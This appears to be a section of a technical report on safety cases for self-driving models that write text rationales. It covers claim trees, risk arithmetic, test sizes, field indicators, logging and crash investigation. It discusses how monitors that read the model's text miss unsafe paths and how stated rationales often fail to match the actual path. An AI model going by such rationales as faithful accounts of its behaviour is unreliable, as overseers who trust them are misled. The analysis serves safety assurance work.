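The tree below is an illustration, not taken from the standards or the published patterns. Its top claim is that, within the car's operating domain, the written reasoning does not raise the risk above the acceptance criterion. "Published studies" means the experiments on driving models discussed so far.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What published studies could support |
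|---|---|---|
| **Role:** the developers have listed everyone and everything that uses the text | Design documents and a check of which software reads the text | Alpamayo's path decoder uses the text; each developer has to establish the other uses |
| **Errors:** the developers know how the text goes wrong and which scenes trigger this | Error rates for each type of scene, and an argument that the tests cover the operating domain | Errors exist and are more common in lane changes; their frequency on the road is unknown |
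| **Influence:** false text cannot change the path by more than a set limit | Text replacement in many scenes, with the largest effect reported | Average effects for a few models, but no upper limit |
| **Protection:** something independent catches the dangerous paths that remain | Tests with deliberately planted errors, and a dependent failure analysis | A monitor that reads the text misses some unsafe paths; no study tested a VLA with an independent envelope |
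| **Tracking:** the developers notice if any of these claims stops being true | Indicators with thresholds, dependable data collection and a plan for responding | None, because no study followed a fleet |

These five claims support the top claim only if a side claim also holds, that the text can cause harm only through the uses listed under "role". A software update that lets another function read the text could defeat this side claim.

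Developers can search for missing claims systematically. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to cars driven by end-to-end AI. It divides requirements, testing and use after release into 15 stages and examines six factors in each: people, machines, materials, methods, measurements and environment. This gives a grid of 90 places to look. For a rationale, checking "materials" under requirements might reveal that nobody specified what the training texts must mention. The grid makes omissions easier to notice, but it can't guarantee that developers will find them all.

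Most of the present studies are more useful as defeaters than as support. A few simulated collisions after false all-clears are enough to reject the claim that text has no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's driving, but far too few to establish a limit on that effect. Averages don't establish a limit either. Manalu and colleagues gave this model rewritten decisions, which moved the end of its path an average of about two metres more than harmless rewording did. That average could come from two extra metres in every scene, or from 20 in one scene out of ten and none in the rest. Only the second would necessarily break a five-metre limit.

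### Multiplying the chances

A rough calculation can show which claim needs the most work. The rate at which false text leads to hazardous behaviour is

λ = T · W · F · U

T is how often the car meets a triggering condition, W is the chance that the model then writes a wrong rationale, F is the chance that the path follows it, and U is the chance that nothing catches the result. With illustrative inputs,

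λ = 0.1 per hour × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.00055 per hour

This is one event in about 1,800 hours, or 550 times the example limit of one per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis driving ten hours a day would have five or six such events every day.

Only U is based on measurement, and the evidence is weak because it covers just nine unsafe paths, two of which the best monitor missed. The 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is about 3% to 60%, so even if the other inputs were exact, the result could range from one event in 14,000 hours to one in 670 hours.

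Not every event would injure someone. In an example in an annex to ISO 21448, the calculation continues from hazardous behaviour to harm:

A = R · P(E) · P(C) · P(S)

The acceptable rate of harm, A, equals the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, R, multiplied by the chances that someone is exposed, that nobody can control the situation and that the harm is severe. If one hazardous event in 100 led to serious harm, the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour would be 100 times the acceptable rate of harm.

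*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies three problems with this example. First, each factor should depend on every earlier step in the chain, not only the previous one. Second, developers have to add up the results for all triggering conditions and behaviours that can cause the same harm. Third, the factors depend on the car's own driving decisions. A car that uses motorways more often will meet more lorries, so data from another system may give the wrong exposure. All three problems also apply to the formula for λ.

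### Why the factors are not independent

The formula is correct only if W, F and U are conditional probabilities. U must be the probability of missing an event *given* that the model wrote a wrong rationale and the path followed it. A monitor that compares text and path would find no mismatch in that case, so U is close to 1 rather than 0.22, and the rate rises to 0.0025 per hour, or one event in 400 hours. A figure like 0.22 could apply only to protection that doesn't rely on the text, and developers would have to measure it separately.

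Bad scenes can also affect several factors at once. Suppose nine out of ten triggering conditions are mild, with a 2% chance of a wrong rationale and a 14% chance that the protection fails. The tenth is severe, perhaps a very low sun, and raises those chances to 32% and 94%. The averages are still 5% and 22%, so a team that measured them separately would again calculate 0.00055 per hour. The true rate is about 0.0016 per hour, three times as high, because both problems are more likely in the severe scenes. F may rise in the same scenes, since false text seems to affect Alpamayo 1.5 most when an obstacle is hard to see.

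Developers can reduce this error by calculating λ for each type of scene and adding the results. They need enough tests of each type to do this, and they still have to account for triggers nobody has listed.

### How many trials are enough?

The rule of three, used earlier to calculate the hours of driving needed without a hazardous event, also applies to individual trials. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failure-free trials, below 0.1% about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

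Using the exact version of this calculation, the table gives the lowest upper bound that each of several test sets in current research could support if no failures had occurred, although failures did occur in most of the tests.

| Test set | Cases | Upper bound after a flawless result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator runs per condition, Nguyen and colleagues | 4 | 53% |
| Unsafe paths with reliable rationales, Yu and colleagues | 9 | 28% |
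| Unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, Yu and colleagues | 15 | 18% |
| Spoken commands per model, Feakins and colleagues | 30 | 10% |
| Rated rationales, Yu and colleagues | 150 | 2% |
| Scenes in NVIDIA's format, Manalu and colleagues | 349 | 0.9% |
| DriveLM scenes, Manalu and colleagues | 799 | 0.4% |

Manalu and colleagues generally ran each scene with three random seeds, but these repeats do not increase the number of independent scenes. The researchers built these sets to find and compare weaknesses, and many are large enough for that, but the sets are too small to establish the low failure rates that a safety case needs.

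Dividing the problem into factors seems to make it much easier. Suppose the limit is one event per million hours and triggers occur 0.1 times per hour. The developers could aim for W = 1%, F = 10% and U = 1%. Demonstrating each of these separately at 95% confidence would take 299, 29 and 299 failure-free trials, whereas testing the car as a whole would take three million hours of driving.

Two things reduce this advantage. First, combining bounds lowers the guaranteed confidence to 100% minus the sum of their separate chances of error, a rule that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* takes from ISO 21448. Three 95% bounds therefore guarantee only 85% confidence overall. To keep 95% overall, the developers need 408, 39 and 408 trials. Second, they still have to justify the trigger rate.

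Tests of U are also hard to obtain, because each has to begin with a wrong rationale that the path follows. At the target rates, such a case occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters with a trigger, or once in 10,000 hours. Waiting for 408 natural cases would take about four million hours, longer than testing the whole car would take. Testers would instead have to plant false sentences and show that these resemble the model's own mistakes in realistic scenes.

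If a failure occurs during a test that allows none, the team can't add more trials until the average looks acceptable, because this increases the chance of passing an unsafe system. It has to start a new test. If the team wants to allow some failures, it has to set the permitted number before testing begins.

Updates are a further problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it would take 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, and changes to the code invalidate such evidence. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a conservative use of earlier evidence reduces the requirement to 69 million miles without a fatality. Developers could try this after retraining a VLA, but they would have to justify how much they infer about the new model from the old one's record.

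### Indicators after release

Testing before release can't settle every doubt about the roads where the car will drive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage such doubts. ISO 21448 also requires a field monitoring process, including checking the risk estimate developers made at release.

UL 4600 requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *Lagging* indicators count events such as collisions, while *leading* indicators give warning before serious harm occurs. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely only on lagging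 indicators.

Here are possible indicators for the claim tree. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Software that reads the text without being on the list | Any case |
| Errors | People beside the lane whom a separate detector reports but the rationale omits | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Influence | Replayed scenes in which a false all-clear delays braking by more than 0.2 seconds | Any case |
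| Protection | Emergency braking by the envelope after a false rationale | More than once in 10,000 hours |
| Tracking | Collisions or near misses without an earlier warning from another indicator | Any case |

The indicator for emergency braking comes from the target rates above, at which a path follows a wrong rationale once in 10,000 hours. The fleet of 1,000 taxis drives that many hours every day, so its engineers would soon notice if the rate were ten times too high. At the limit of one uncaught event per million hours, they would wait 100 days on average to see one.

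The indicator in the last row, which Ratiu and colleagues call a *meta-SPI*, is a check on the others. It is needed because an indicator below its threshold doesn't prove the claim. If the separate detector and the VLA both miss a person, for example, the second indicator doesn't count the miss. Ratiu and colleagues also warn that a response may come too late. Depending on the risk, the operator might lower the cars' speed, exclude certain roads or take the whole fleet out of service while engineers look for the cause.

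Frequent updates weaken the evidence that event-free driving can provide. The example fleet would drive three million hours in 300 days, enough to support the limit of one event per million hours if none occurred. If the developers retrain the model every 30 days, each version accumulates only 300,000 event-free hours, which supports a limit of one event per 100,000 hours.

### What to log

Storing every rationale takes only about seven megabytes per hour, assuming ten plans per second and about 200 characters per rationale. But the text alone is of little use, because engineers can't check it against the scene or test whether it affected the path.

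For each plan, the car should also store the path, the time, the model version and any alarm. It should record whether a driver or remote operator saw the text, and which plan the steering and brakes were following. Camera images take much more space, so the car could keep the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them after hard braking, an alarm or a collision. To reproduce the model's output, engineers also need the car's past motion, the navigation instruction and the random numbers the model used.

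Saving only scenes that trigger an alarm would bias the record, since the most dangerous errors may not trigger one. Developers could also save a small random sample of ordinary driving to estimate how many errors their alarms miss.

### Can an investigator believe the rationale?

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb, and the model's log contains "road is clear". This doesn't establish that the model failed to detect the person, because the model may leave out people who aren't affecting its plan. It also doesn't establish that the sentence prevented the car from braking.

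With a complete log, the investigator can test these explanations:

1. Run the same model on the logged inputs with the same random numbers. If it doesn't reproduce the logged text and path, the later steps may not apply to the crash.
2. Reword "road is clear" without changing its meaning, to see how much the path changes for trivial reasons.
3. Replace it with "Pedestrian entering the lane, so I will stop." If the path now brakes in time, the false text probably contributed to the crash. If it doesn't, correcting the text would not have been enough.
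4. Erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model write and plan again. If neither output changes, the original plan probably didn't respond to the person at all. If only the path changes, the model did respond to the person but didn't mention them.

The investigator should repeat the last three steps with other random numbers and similar scenes, since a single result could be a coincidence. A replacement sentence may also be unlike anything the model would have written in that scene. The tests can therefore support a conclusion about what contributed to the crash, but they can't fully explain why the model chose its path.

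Investigators should be especially cautious about the reasons a model gives for steering. In a left-right test by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo R1's path matched its stated direction in only 59 of 121 scenes, and version 1.5 also matched about half the time. The test ignored the road's shape, however, so an investigator who reads "nudge left" should compare the path with the lane before accepting or rejecting the statement.

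A manufacturer might quote a sensible rationale to show that its car behaved reasonably, and an injured person's lawyer might quote a false one to show that it didn't. If the log contains no images or random numbers, nobody can run these tests, so the rationale is evidence only of what the model wrote.
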